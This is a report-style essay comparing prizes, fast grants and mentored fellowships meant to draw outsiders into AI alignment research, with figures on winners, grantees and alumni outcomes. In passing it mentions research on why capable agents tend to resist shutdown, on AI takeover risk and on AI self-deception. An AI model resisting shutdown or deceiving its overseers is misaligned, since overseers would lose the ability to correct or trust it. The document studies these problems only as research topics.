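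Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who shared first prize in the second round, were AI researchers at the Australian National University, and Everitt was also at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Some readers objected to this award. In a comment under Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*, one asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should go to a 67-page paper that was under way before the round began. Christiano replied that he wanted good alignment work to be funded consistently, whoever did it. If he paid only for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, he said, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had prompted their work.

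This is a reasonable defence of the award. It also means that recruiting outsiders wasn't Christiano's main aim, so it would be unfair to call the prize a failure because insiders won. Some insiders did write more because of it. Garrabrant said he had left his first winning post about 20% finished in a drafts folder for months and probably wouldn't have completed it without the contest.

The organizers described three more winners, Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu, as unaffiliated, so we know only that they didn't represent an institution. They could have been students, programmers or people living off savings. Mennen, at least, wasn't new to the field. He recalled having one of his winning ideas at AI Summer Fellows 2017, a training programme for people interested in alignment research.

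Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave no affiliations for the winners of the last two rounds. Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who shared a first prize, were colleagues at MIRI. The results don't show what Ryan Carey or Wei Dai did for a living.

After the final round, a reader who worked on the LessWrong site said that, as far as he could see, none of the winners had a full-time project outside alignment, and all of them either worked on alignment or had enough financial support to concentrate on it for the prize. He hadn't entered because he had a job and thought a winning entry would take him about a month.

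Turner replied that when he won his first award, he was researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework. He had worked on his entry in his spare time, for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months. The core idea came to him within an hour of starting to think about a well-known list of problems in AI safety. He wrote much of a follow-up post on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland. He had no research funding during the school year, so he spent part of his time as a teaching assistant.

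Turner is therefore the clearest outsider among the 14, and a counterexample to the reader's claim. But he was already moving into the field. He had developed the idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and had finished an internship there by the time he won a first prize in the fourth round (CHAI, 2019). A student can also find ten spare hours a week more easily than most people with full-time jobs, so the reader was largely right about who had time to enter.

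ARC published the names of the ELK contest winners but not their occupations. It said that eight people had won in the first batch, but its list contains only seven different names. One of the four retroactive prizes went to Maxwell, who had already won money from Christiano in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize.

ARC would have given Karnofsky $15,000 for his proposal if he hadn't been on its board. He described himself as having next to no formal technical education, and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, much of it away from a computer. Evidently a person could write a good proposal without a technical degree. But Karnofsky had also spent a great deal of time discussing AI safety with Christiano, and far fewer people have that advantage than have a computer science degree.

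Other people who commented on the contest came from the software industry. A programmer with about 15 years' experience planned to take a day off to work on his entry. A machine-learning engineer came up with two strategies in two hours but was reluctant to submit them in case he wasted ARC's time. ARC urged him to send them in. An unsuccessful entrant said he had spent a long time on ideas that didn't work, and had learned some basics of modern machine learning. ARC's contest reached people who didn't work on alignment, but it isn't clear that it reached many philosophers or economists.

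AI Alignment Awards gave some of its main prizes to people trained in philosophy. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won the largest, $16,000, for theorems about why useful agents tend to resist or seek shutdown, and a proposal for avoiding this. Paul de Font-Reaulx, a graduate student in philosophy, won $5,000 for an essay on how AI systems might predict human values. Together they won about a third of the $61,000 in main prizes, though this doesn't prove that the contest introduced either of them to alignment.

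Another $6,000 went to a team from Anthropic for a large experimental paper in which they used language models to generate 154 sets of test questions. That was an odd choice of winner for a contest aimed at people new to the field. The organizers paid only three of the four authors because the fourth, Ethan Perez, had advised the contest. They didn't say what the other four main winners did, so counting them as outsiders would be a guess.

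The Worldviews Contest drew economists, probably because economics can help answer the question it asked. Basil Halperin, then a doctoral student in economics, shared a $50,000 first prize with Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for using financial markets as evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI in the next 30 years. Zach Freitas-Groff, another economist, won $37,500 for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from the frequency of comparable events, and like the other three, he did not have to learn how to train a neural network.

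The contest also rewarded people much closer to alignment. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for an essay on the safety of AI systems that imitate people, and later updated it with Hutter, one of the 2018 winners. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

### The dispute over the judges

When AI Alignment Awards opened, its organizers named four judges: Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. A commenter called Jan skimmed their publication records and found that between them they had one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference. Langosco, a PhD student with ten citations, had the most recognizable machine-learning credentials of the four. Jan expected them to judge well. He worried, though, that a machine-learning researcher from outside the alignment community might look at the panel and conclude that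 alignment had hundreds of thousands of dollars to give away but no senior expert willing to take the field seriously.

Sam Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, agreed. He thought the combination of large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look suspicious to established researchers. He said the contest might produce good work, but the damage to the field's reputation could cancel out much of the benefit. Bowman was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. He admitted it raised some of the same concerns, but thought a larger panel, outside reviewers and partly measurable criteria reduced them.

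The organizers answered that they had chosen people who understood the two problems. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares of a foundational paper on corrigibility. Few other people had thought about either problem in depth. The organizers would have preferred measurable criteria too, but didn't think anyone had defined the problems well enough to write such criteria. Several machine-learning researchers had looked at the plans before the launch, and none had called the panel extremely weird. The contest also wasn't mainly for established researchers.

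Jan wasn't convinced. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his own laboratory would react as he and Bowman had described, and pointed out that the problem was easy to fix. That seems right, since the organizers could have kept their four experts and added a well-known professor, and they did invite suggestions. But neither side knew how many people had stayed away because of the panel. A philosopher like Marta probably wouldn't have looked up anyone's conference papers, though she might have wondered why the panel had no philosophers.

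Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, wondered how Soares and Wentworth would treat more modest proposals. He associated them with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, which he considered a minority opinion in AI safety. He thought researchers had mostly solved the technical side of corrigibility and that getting companies to use the solutions was harder. He also disliked the term "research contest" for something that began with a 500-word essay judged by students. The organizers replied that students would screen entries only if there were many. Holtman offered to join the panel, and the organizers asked him to send details of his background.

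Langosco and three others judged the first round, and Soares, Ngo and Wentworth chose the winners. Neither Holtman nor any senior machine-learning professor was a judge. Holtman's fear about modest proposals may have been exaggerated, though, since Thornley's winning entry included a method for training agents with standard reinforcement learning. Soares called the entry a great start but wished it were much shorter.

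## The case for fast grants, and what they have funded

One reader didn't enter the AI Alignment Prize because he had a job and thought a winning entry would take him a month. A professor has the same problem on a larger scale, because she also has students to support. Suppose a physicist who runs a group of doctoral students suspects that one of her methods could make AI training more predictable. She can't drop her teaching for a month to write a contest entry, and she can't ask a student to spend a year on the idea in the hope that a prize will eventually cover the stipend, because the student needs the income now.

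A grant provides money before the work is done, so a physicist can keep her job and her standing in physics while putting one person on alignment. OpenAI's 2023 grant programme budgeted $75,000 for a graduate student's yearly stipend. At that rate, the largest prize from AI Alignment Awards, $16,000, would support a student for about eleven weeks, and only after the student had finished the work and won.

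Applying also has to be quick. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) estimates that at least half of active researchers are likely to give up on US federal grants when fewer than about 20% of applications succeed. Those researchers wanted money for work in their own field. An outsider can do without alignment money, so she presumably gives up sooner. Most alignment funders can't accept a fifth of their applicants (Harms funded eight out of more than 100), but they can keep the form short enough that rejected applicants lose only an afternoon.

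Long application forms have some merit, though. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2022) analysed survey data on how scientists spend their time and found a pattern consistent with grant writing having scientific value of its own. Someone entering a new field may discover that her idea doesn't work while writing the proposal.

### The COVID-19 programme

Fast grants got their name from a programme for COVID-19 researchers. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, came up with it during a five-minute call in March 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). Some leading scientists were then waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants to study the new virus. RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness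 of science funding models* (2021) quotes Cowen, Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu recalling that they had expected the US government to make funding decisions in days, if not hours, and were surprised that money wasn't readily available.

They set up their own scheme in ten days. The application form took less than half an hour to fill in, and they planned to decide within 48 hours and pay within a week. They received 4,000 applications in the first week.

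The organizers later surveyed the people they had funded, and Cowen gave the results in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), on his blog Marginal Revolution. 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said it sped their work up by a few months. One recipient was the Yale team that developed SalivaDirect, a successful spit test. The team hadn't been able to get timely funding from its own school of public health, although Yale has an endowment of over $30 billion.

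The 64% figure is probably too high, because the recipients were answering their funder and may have underestimated their chances of finding money elsewhere. But even half that figure would be impressive for a grant that takes half an hour to apply for.

The result is harder to apply to alignment. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, the organizers had invited academic scientists who were already working on COVID-19. These scientists knew which experiment they wanted to run but didn't have enough money. The physicist who already has a method is in a similar position, but Marta, the philosopher who has only recently heard of corrigibility, still has to find out which questions are worth asking.

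There is also an argument for making fast grants small. David Lang ran a programme that made about 250 science grants in three years, mostly of less than $10,000. In *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, an essay for the Good Science Project, Lang (2024) reports that an experienced funder of ambitious research could find no correlation between a grant's size and the project's success. He concludes that when results are this hard to predict, funders should favour small grants because they can make more of them. This is only one funder's recollection. Funders also usually give bigger grants to projects that need more money, so it doesn't follow that a laboratory could do the same work on a tenth of the budget. But a small grant does make sense for someone like Marta, who mainly needs a few months to find out whether she has anything to contribute.

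### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on superalignment, its term for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. That December it launched the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The programme was inspired by Collison's, according to a newsletter summarized in PulseAugur's *OpenAI's Superalignment project receives $10 million in funding*.

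The main grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, for projects lasting one to two years, according to a notice from the University of Technology Sydney. Graduate students could instead apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, with half paid as a stipend and half set aside for computing and other research costs. OpenAI said it was actively looking for people who wanted to work on alignment for the first time.

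OpenAI told applicants to keep the main application short and to explain their background, their plan and why the work mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence. It hoped to pay students' computing funds to them directly, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend them. Grantees would also join an online chat group with OpenAI's researchers and other people in the field, and OpenAI planned to hold office hours. Grantees would therefore get some support beyond money, though less than a mentored fellowship provides.

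OpenAI also kept the paperwork after the award light, asking for a brief email every quarter and a write-up at the end. It expected grantees to make their results public. It capped a university's overheads at 10% of a project's direct costs so that most of the money would go to the research.

Applications opened on 14 December 2023 and closed on 18 February 2024. Decisions took four weeks, and OpenAI aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval, so a successful applicant who applied on the last day could expect to be paid by mid-April. This was slower than the COVID-19 scheme, but still fast enough for a professor to put a student on the project that spring. Universities could add delays. UTS, for example, set an earlier internal deadline and had its grants office submit every application.

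The programme was open to outsiders, but OpenAI designed it mainly for machine-learning researchers. It described steering systems smarter than people as "a solvable machine learning problem", and most of the research directions it suggested were machine-learning topics, such as interpretability and checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In the paper released at the launch, the team assumed that aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe wouldn't require first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. Marta could have applied, but she would have proposed work on the kind of question OpenAI hoped to postpone.

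OpenAI put weak-to-strong generalization at the top of its list. People usually train AI systems by judging their answers, and they will be poor judges of systems that know much more than they do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023) described a way to study this problem with existing models, by having a small model supervise a large one. Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, using correct answers to a language task, and it reached a little over 60% accuracy. They then trained the much larger GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including its mistakes.

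In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 did much better than the small model supervising it, rather than just copying its mistakes, though not as well as when it was trained on correct answers. The same pattern appeared across 22 language tasks. OpenAI then changed the training so that GPT-4 could more easily keep its confident answers when the small model disagreed. With this change, a supervisor that was right about 60% of the time could produce a student that was right more than 80% of the time. OpenAI put GPT-4's performance under a GPT-2-level supervisor close to that of GPT-3.5.

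Burns acknowledged that the results were worse for reward models, which companies use to train chatbots on human preferences and which matter more for alignment. Burns also cautioned that a future system may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, so it might copy its supervisors' mistakes more faithfully than GPT-4 did.

He still thought the topic was ideal for newcomers, because the experiments need little computing power and researchers can make progress without knowing alignment deeply. He expected ideas from neighbouring areas, such as making models robust, to apply here too. In his view, the field mostly needed more people "just doing what they do best". This is more or less the whole case for fast grants, and it seems right for specialists in machine learning.

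Burns also promised more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on weak-to-strong generalization over the following year, alongside $7 million in grants. FAR.AI, the research organization that published his talk, notes that OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants programme, so it seems never to have awarded any. OpenAI may have made the change within days, since Burns spoke on 9 December and the launch announcement on 14 December mentions $10 million in grants but no prizes.

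It's a pity OpenAI didn't keep both the grants and the prizes, because using them on the same question in the same year would have allowed about as fair a comparison as this field is likely to get. The prizes would also have been fairly easy to judge, since anyone can measure a model's accuracy. But Burns thought researchers also needed to improve the experimental setup, and a prize for the best score would have encouraged them to leave its flaws alone.

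### Who got the money

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the people it funded, how many there were, which fields they came from or how much of the $10 million it paid out. It should have most of this information, because it asked every grantee for a write-up. The $10 million could have funded at most 100 awards at the $100,000 minimum, or 66 if all of it went to student fellowships.

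Without a list, the evidence comes from the grantees. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges an OpenAI Superalignment grant to one co-author, identified only as RS, who also had support from Stanford Data Science. The paper is about technical tools for governing AI, which wasn't one of the directions OpenAI had named. OpenAI may have given its grantees plenty of freedom, or RS may just have been working on several things at once. An acknowledgement like this shows who was supporting a researcher, but it is weak evidence that the grant produced the paper.

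Another recipient was Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Virginia. In 2025 Forbes put him on a list of notable people under 30 for his work on improving AI's reasoning and developing the technology more responsibly, according to UVA Engineering. Meng described his research as tackling alignment challenges, so he was evidently still interested in the subject a year after the grants. But he is a computer scientist, and nothing about RS's grant suggests that RS is a philosopher or an economist. Two recipients are far too few to judge the programme's overall effect.

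It is also too early to count how many recipients will stay in alignment. A student who began a one-year fellowship in April 2024 would have finished in April 2025, so nobody can know until April 2027 whether she is still in the field two years later. For recipients of two-year grants, the wait is a year longer.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the basic weak-to-strong generalization experiment with small open models and found the effect consistently across 21 datasets. It then tried several ways of strengthening the effect, with mostly negative results. Only a version of OpenAI's confidence adjustment showed possible signs of helping consistently.

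*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) offers an explanation of when the effect occurs. Some training examples contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can recognize and a harder one that only the strong model can learn. The weak model uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the strong model learns the harder pattern from them. The more such examples there are, the better the strong model should do. Researchers were still working on the theory in May 2026, when *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cited at least seven later papers on the subject.

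It isn't clear how much of this the grants paid for. OpenAI had also published a striking result and released its code, which might have been enough to attract researchers looking for a paper topic. Other funders also helped, including FAR.AI, which funded Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley to use weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems in games such as chess and Go.

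### The Alignment Project's slower selection

UK AISI's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 but did not announce its first awards until the following year, so it is not a fast grant programme. It reached much further outside machine learning than OpenAI's programme seems to have done, and UK AISI has published the full list of recipients.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usability of the results and strength of the team, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Its staff worked with these applicants on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding.

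Only about 7.5% of applicants succeeded, well below the 20% at which von Hippel and von Hippel expect researchers to give up. But seven in eight applicants wrote only a first-stage proposal, and 59% of those who did the rest of the work got a grant. Like a short form, this staged process limits the effort most applicants lose if they fail, while serious candidates still get whatever benefit there is in thinking a proposal through. They also do that thinking with people who know the field, which should help an outsider a good deal.

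The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The fund totalled about £27 million, and the average grant was roughly £450,000, enough to pay several people for a couple of years. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the total, two years after running its own programme. It said its contribution would not influence the selection and would pay for more of the projects that had already passed expert review.

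Some of the recipients are the kind of established academic that supporters of grants have in mind. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. One part of their project models how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. Another concerns what they call memory design. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, whereas an employer can't make an employee forget a conversation. The developer might, for instance, question the system twice about a suspicious transaction and wipe its memory in between, so that it can't recall its first answer and repeat it. Economists have had little reason to study such arrangements before.

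Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are bringing a method inspired by physics to AI alignment. During training, a procedure called an optimizer adjusts an AI model step by step until it performs well. Many models would perform equally well, and it's hard to predict which one the optimizer will arrive at. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an optimizer whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it on larger models and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards aligned ones.

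Two more recipients, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, are professors in Stanford's department of management science and engineering, according to the department's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training could produce an AI system that is misaligned and catastrophically dangerous. John Duchi, who teaches statistics and electrical engineering at Stanford, leads a second project, with Van Roy and Johari, on what data an AI system would need to reflect people's honest preferences.

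One grant went to a group that was not new to the subject, though its research may be excellent. LawZero is a nonprofit that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

The projects are less than a year old, so their plans are more informative than any results would be. On paper, at least, the Alignment Project got senior people from economics, statistics and physics to commit to a piece of alignment research, which no alignment contest had clearly done.

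### New work or a new label

These people may have committed to very little. A professor who wants money for her existing research has good reason to find a connection to alignment, and a short proposal lets her assert one without giving reviewers much to check.

Researchers can especially easily recast existing work as research on weak-to-strong generalization. The idea of training a model on unreliable labels and hoping it will be more accurate than they are is old, and the data-centric paper lists several established fields that grew out of it, including semi-supervised learning and weak supervision. A statistician who has studied unreliable labels for ten years could turn her next paper into alignment research by rewriting the introduction.

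It may not matter if a researcher relabels her existing work as alignment. If her theorem shows when a strong model will overcome its supervisor's mistakes, it is useful for alignment even if she used to call the subject something else. Funders want outsiders for the tools they have already developed, so it would be strange to object when outsiders use those tools.

A funder should worry about paying for a paper that would have appeared anyway and that ignores what makes the alignment version of the problem different. One such difference, which Burns warned about, is that future systems may be better at copying human errors. The grant has redirected the statistician if she builds an experiment to test for that, but probably not if she runs her usual methods on her usual datasets.

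The Stanford optimizer can be viewed in the same way. De Luca and Silverstein had developed it before the grant, and one aim of the project is to find out whether a technical change to the model makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would like to know. The project also attempts to steer training towards aligned solutions, and it seems much less likely that anyone would have paid for that as physics. A funder could insist on this part of the work, and UK AISI's long second stage gave it a chance to do so. OpenAI's four weeks left less time to discuss it.

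### Proposals and insiders

A panel choosing among short proposals can judge little beyond each applicant's record and how well they write about the problem. Both favour people already in the field. OpenAI wanted applicants to explain crisply why their work mattered for alignment. An experienced alignment researcher could do that in ten minutes, while a researcher from another field might need a month of reading first and could still get it wrong.

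Some funders rely on insiders even more directly. FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it has limited capacity to evaluate applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts. Until it holds the open calls it plans, an outsider needs to know one of those experts.

The same academics can also receive funding from more than one programme. Open Philanthropy funded Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. He later led one of the 27 projects in a $10 million programme from Schmidt Sciences, according to *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025). A supporter of grants could reasonably take this as a sign that professors can stay interested after a grant gets them started. But researchers whom an earlier programme had already funded don't count as new recruits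 for a later one.

UK AISI's help with proposals partly addresses the problem of vocabulary, but it came only after the shortlist, too late to help the 700 or so applicants who had already failed to make their relevance clear. Harms let several applicants revise their proposals after feedback, which is more generous but would be hard to do for 800 applicants.

A funder could also ask questions that outsiders already know how to answer. The AI Safety Fund, which four leading AI companies and several philanthropies support, asked for proposals on specific subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. It gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, at the California Institute of Technology, is about using AI to detect engineered biological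 threats. A protein researcher doesn't need to learn alignment terminology to apply for that. However, most of these projects aren't alignment research in the sense used here, and it would be much harder to write such a specific call on corrigibility, because researchers still disagree about what the word means.

### When the money stops

A year is a short time to learn a field and contribute to it. OpenAI's student fellowship initially lasted a year, and OpenAI hoped to continue it if things went well. OpenAI later dissolved its superalignment team, according to a New Yorker investigation described in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI (2026) has since launched a fellowship that lasts less than five months. The AI Safety Fund also lost its original manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum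 took over the fund and kept making grants.

A newcomer can't do much about any of this. If a student spends six months learning the basics and another six on a first project, her funding runs out about when she becomes useful.

This is less of a problem for the people whom fast grants suit best. The physicist and her student could find out whether the work was worth doing without giving up their positions. The physicist has a permanent job, and when the grant ends, her student can go back to the stipend that the group's other doctoral students receive. The student will have lost some time on her thesis, unless the alignment project becomes a chapter of it.

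Marta has no such position to return to once her contract ends. Under Lang's approach, a funder would give her a few thousand dollars first and more if the early work looked good, so that neither of them had to commit a year to an untested idea. This only works if there is still a funder when she applies for the second grant.

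## The case for mentored fellowships and residencies, and where their fellows went

Most of the proposals in ARC's ELK contest explored approaches its staff had already considered. Many entrants must have spent time on ideas that Paul Christiano could have ruled out in a ten-minute conversation.

The argument for mentored fellowships is that outsiders mostly lack what they would have learned in that conversation. Experienced researchers know which problems matter, which obvious answers have failed, and what a result would need to show to change anyone's mind. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down. For example, few researchers publish a paper about an idea they dropped after a week. If this is what Marta is missing, she might get it from a weekly meeting with someone who works on corrigibility, but not from a $20,000 grant.

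*Retrospective*, by the PIBBSS organizers Nora and Dusan, reports that a fellow learned in 2023 that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over one-to-one to AI models, and that some may not be useful there at all. A neuroscientist working alone might have learned this only after a year of work and a rejected paper.

In a 2024 MATS alumni survey, 72% of respondents said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. One said the most valuable part had been quickly absorbing experienced researchers' models of the world. Another described learning by osmosis from seminars, other mentors and people at parties. Fellows may therefore need contact with the wider field at least as much as they need a mentor.

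Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks that without such programmes, junior researchers would get funding, move to a city with a lot of alignment research and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He has an obvious interest in this comparison, but his account is a fair description of what a fast grant would do for Marta.

### From application to job

MATS has been the most open of the mentored fellowships about how it chooses people. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and scored the rest against a rubric. Around 600 of them then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

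The MATS rubric for experimental projects puts applicants from other fields at a disadvantage. Research skills make up half of the score, but MATS multiplies that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the projects she wants to join. Someone with 8 out of 10 on everything would score 8.0 if her research was directly relevant and 6.4 if it was distant. Technical execution makes up another 35%. Half of that is machine-learning engineering and only a fifth is mathematics, so even an excellent mathematician can earn at most 7% of the total score for mathematical skill.

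It isn't clear that this weighting picks the best fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. Each cohort supplied fewer than 70 fellows. All of them had already been admitted, so applications may be more informative about the whole pool. In the 2026 data, the score for machine-learning engineering didn't help predict which applicants the mentors would want.

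Applying can also take a long time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors. That is two thirds of the time that unsuccessful entrants in the InnoCentive survey spent on a submission, though those entrants produced a solution. Yeedrag recommended taking care over the general part of the application, because most other fellowships ask similar questions.

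The next step is matching applicants with mentors. MATS has applicants and mentors rank each other and uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer. This suits people who already know whose work they like. PIBBSS tells applicants they don't need a specific project, and helps them find a mentor and develop a project during the interviews.

Marta's best match at MATS would probably be Abram Demski, an AI Alignment Prize winner who studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, he says an applicant's fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. He would consider a philosopher with almost no mathematics, but he expects they would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs.

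How much say fellows have over their projects varies widely. Demski talks with his fellows about his research and their interests, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In the largest stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects in a single session. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and they can also pitch their own.

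Most MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They also have research managers, who track their progress and help when they get stuck.

The 2023 PIBBSS fellowship illustrates what a cohort adds. Fellows took part in reading groups on AI risk, worked remotely for the first half of the summer, and then shared an office in Prague for six weeks. They wrote three reports on their goals and progress, which included imagining why the project might fail. The fellowship ended with a symposium that drew about 170 visitors. One fellow counted about 30 new people they would feel comfortable sending research questions to.

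Three months is rarely long enough to finish a research project, so several programmes offer extensions. MATS fellows can apply for an extension of six to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of applicants got one. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70% of recent fellows were on funded extensions of up to six months. A MATS fellow who gets the longest extension will have spent well over a year in the field, longer than OpenAI's 2023 student fellowship lasted.

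The last step is finding a job, and fellowships help with this through credentials and contacts as well as training. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 respondents credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Outsiders need the credentials and contacts more than computer science graduates do. An employer who has never hired a philosopher, for example, may well want to hear from a colleague who has worked with one.

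### Programmes built for outsiders

In September 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, announced a fellowship for philosophy PhD students and postdocs. It would run from January to August 2023 and pay each fellow $60,000 plus student fees and a housing stipend (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). Open Philanthropy gave a $1,433,000 grant to support the fellowship, a workshop on making models robust, and prizes in AI safety competitions.

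CAIS wanted philosophers to find confused concepts in the AI safety literature, clarify them and publish the results. Much of their contact with other researchers came through visiting speakers. Of the 13 speakers CAIS names, nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Shelly Kagan and Hilary Greaves, and four were AI researchers.

CAIS reported that the fellows had produced 18 papers, "soon to be published", on subjects such as corrigibility and interpretability. Its list of fellowship news, which ends in October 2023, gives the titles of at least 13 papers. Four had been published or accepted by journals, and the rest were drafts. The fellows also organized several workshops and created a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety.

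The same list includes work by ten philosophers: Mitchell Barrington, William D'Alessandro, J. Dmitri Gallow, Simon Goldstein, Jacqueline Harding, Cameron Kirk-Giannini, Nicholas Laskowski, Robert Long, Nathaniel Sharadin and Elliott Thornley. If all ten were fellows, their basic grants totaled $600,000, less than half of the $1,433,000 that Open Philanthropy gave. Dividing the whole sum by 18 would therefore give a misleading cost per philosophy paper.

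Thornley also won the largest prize from AI Alignment Awards, for theorems about shutdown, and CAIS lists a draft called "The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems" among its fellows' work. The contest's most successful philosopher evidently had more than his evenings for this work. The organizers of the prize and the fellowship can both count him as a success, and it is hard to say how much credit either program deserves.

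Anyone still doing alignment research in August 2025 would count as a lasting researcher, but CAIS does not appear to have published a follow-up on its fellows' careers. Ten people would be easy to track. The papers show that philosophers could produce relevant work within a few months, but not how many of them stayed in alignment research.

PIBBSS recruits more widely, from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems. In 2023 it accepted 18 fellows and paired most of them with one of 11 mentors. A few worked without a mentor because the organizers liked their plans and had enough evidence that these fellows could work alone. Nora and Dusan thought this had essentially worked well. Running the programme took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

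The projects varied widely. Matthew Lutz, who had studied how army ants behave in groups, tested whether groups of language models have abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks. George Deane explored whether AI systems could deceive themselves through a mechanism like one from cognitive science, in which people avoid attending to what they don't want to know. Martín Soto looked for an algorithm with certain properties that decision theorists want in an ideal agent. He found one with many of them and worked out which properties conflict. Another fellow, Erin Cooper, submitted no written work.

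Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, wrote about using liability law to make AI companies pay for the risks they create. The organizers list helping him move into AI alignment as one of the programme's highlights, although his paper is closer to AI governance than to alignment research as defined here.

Nora and Dusan judged that PIBBSS had done better than in 2022. Fellows had about three more years of research experience on average, and more of them seemed committed to working on AI risk. Some went on to teach university courses on AI safety, join other fellowships or become PIBBSS research affiliates. The organizers gave examples but no count, and they chose which testimonials to include. One mentor wrote that there was a 20% chance that a fellow would "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die", which is hard to use as evidence.

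PIBBSS reported similar results in 2024, with more senior fellows and several moves into AI safety. A mentor described one result as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). This praise is more believable than a prediction that a newcomer will surpass everyone, and writing a better paper than most specialists is still a good use of one summer.

### The large general programmes

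MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the Astra Fellowship accept people from other fields but don't reserve places for them. They also train far more people than the programmes for philosophers and natural scientists.

| Programme | Fellows | From outside machine learning | Still in the field | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, 2023 | About 10 | All | No figure | |
| PIBBSS, 2023 | 18 | Most, by design | Examples only | The organizers |
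| MATS, first four cohorts | About 157 | No figure | 78% of 72 respondents | MATS; 46% replied |
| MATS, all alumni before 2026 | About 446 | No figure | 75% | MATS; no response rate given |
| Anthropic Fellows, since early 2025 | Over 200 | No figure | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic | Anthropic; no response rate given |
| Nine fellowships combined | 647 profiles | No figure | About 80% | Clay, mostly from LinkedIn |

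MATS's 2024 survey is the easiest of these to interpret because it gives a response rate. Of the 72 respondents, who had finished the programme between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Across everyone surveyed, the combined share would be about 36% if none of the people who didn't reply had stayed in the field, and about 90% if all of them had.

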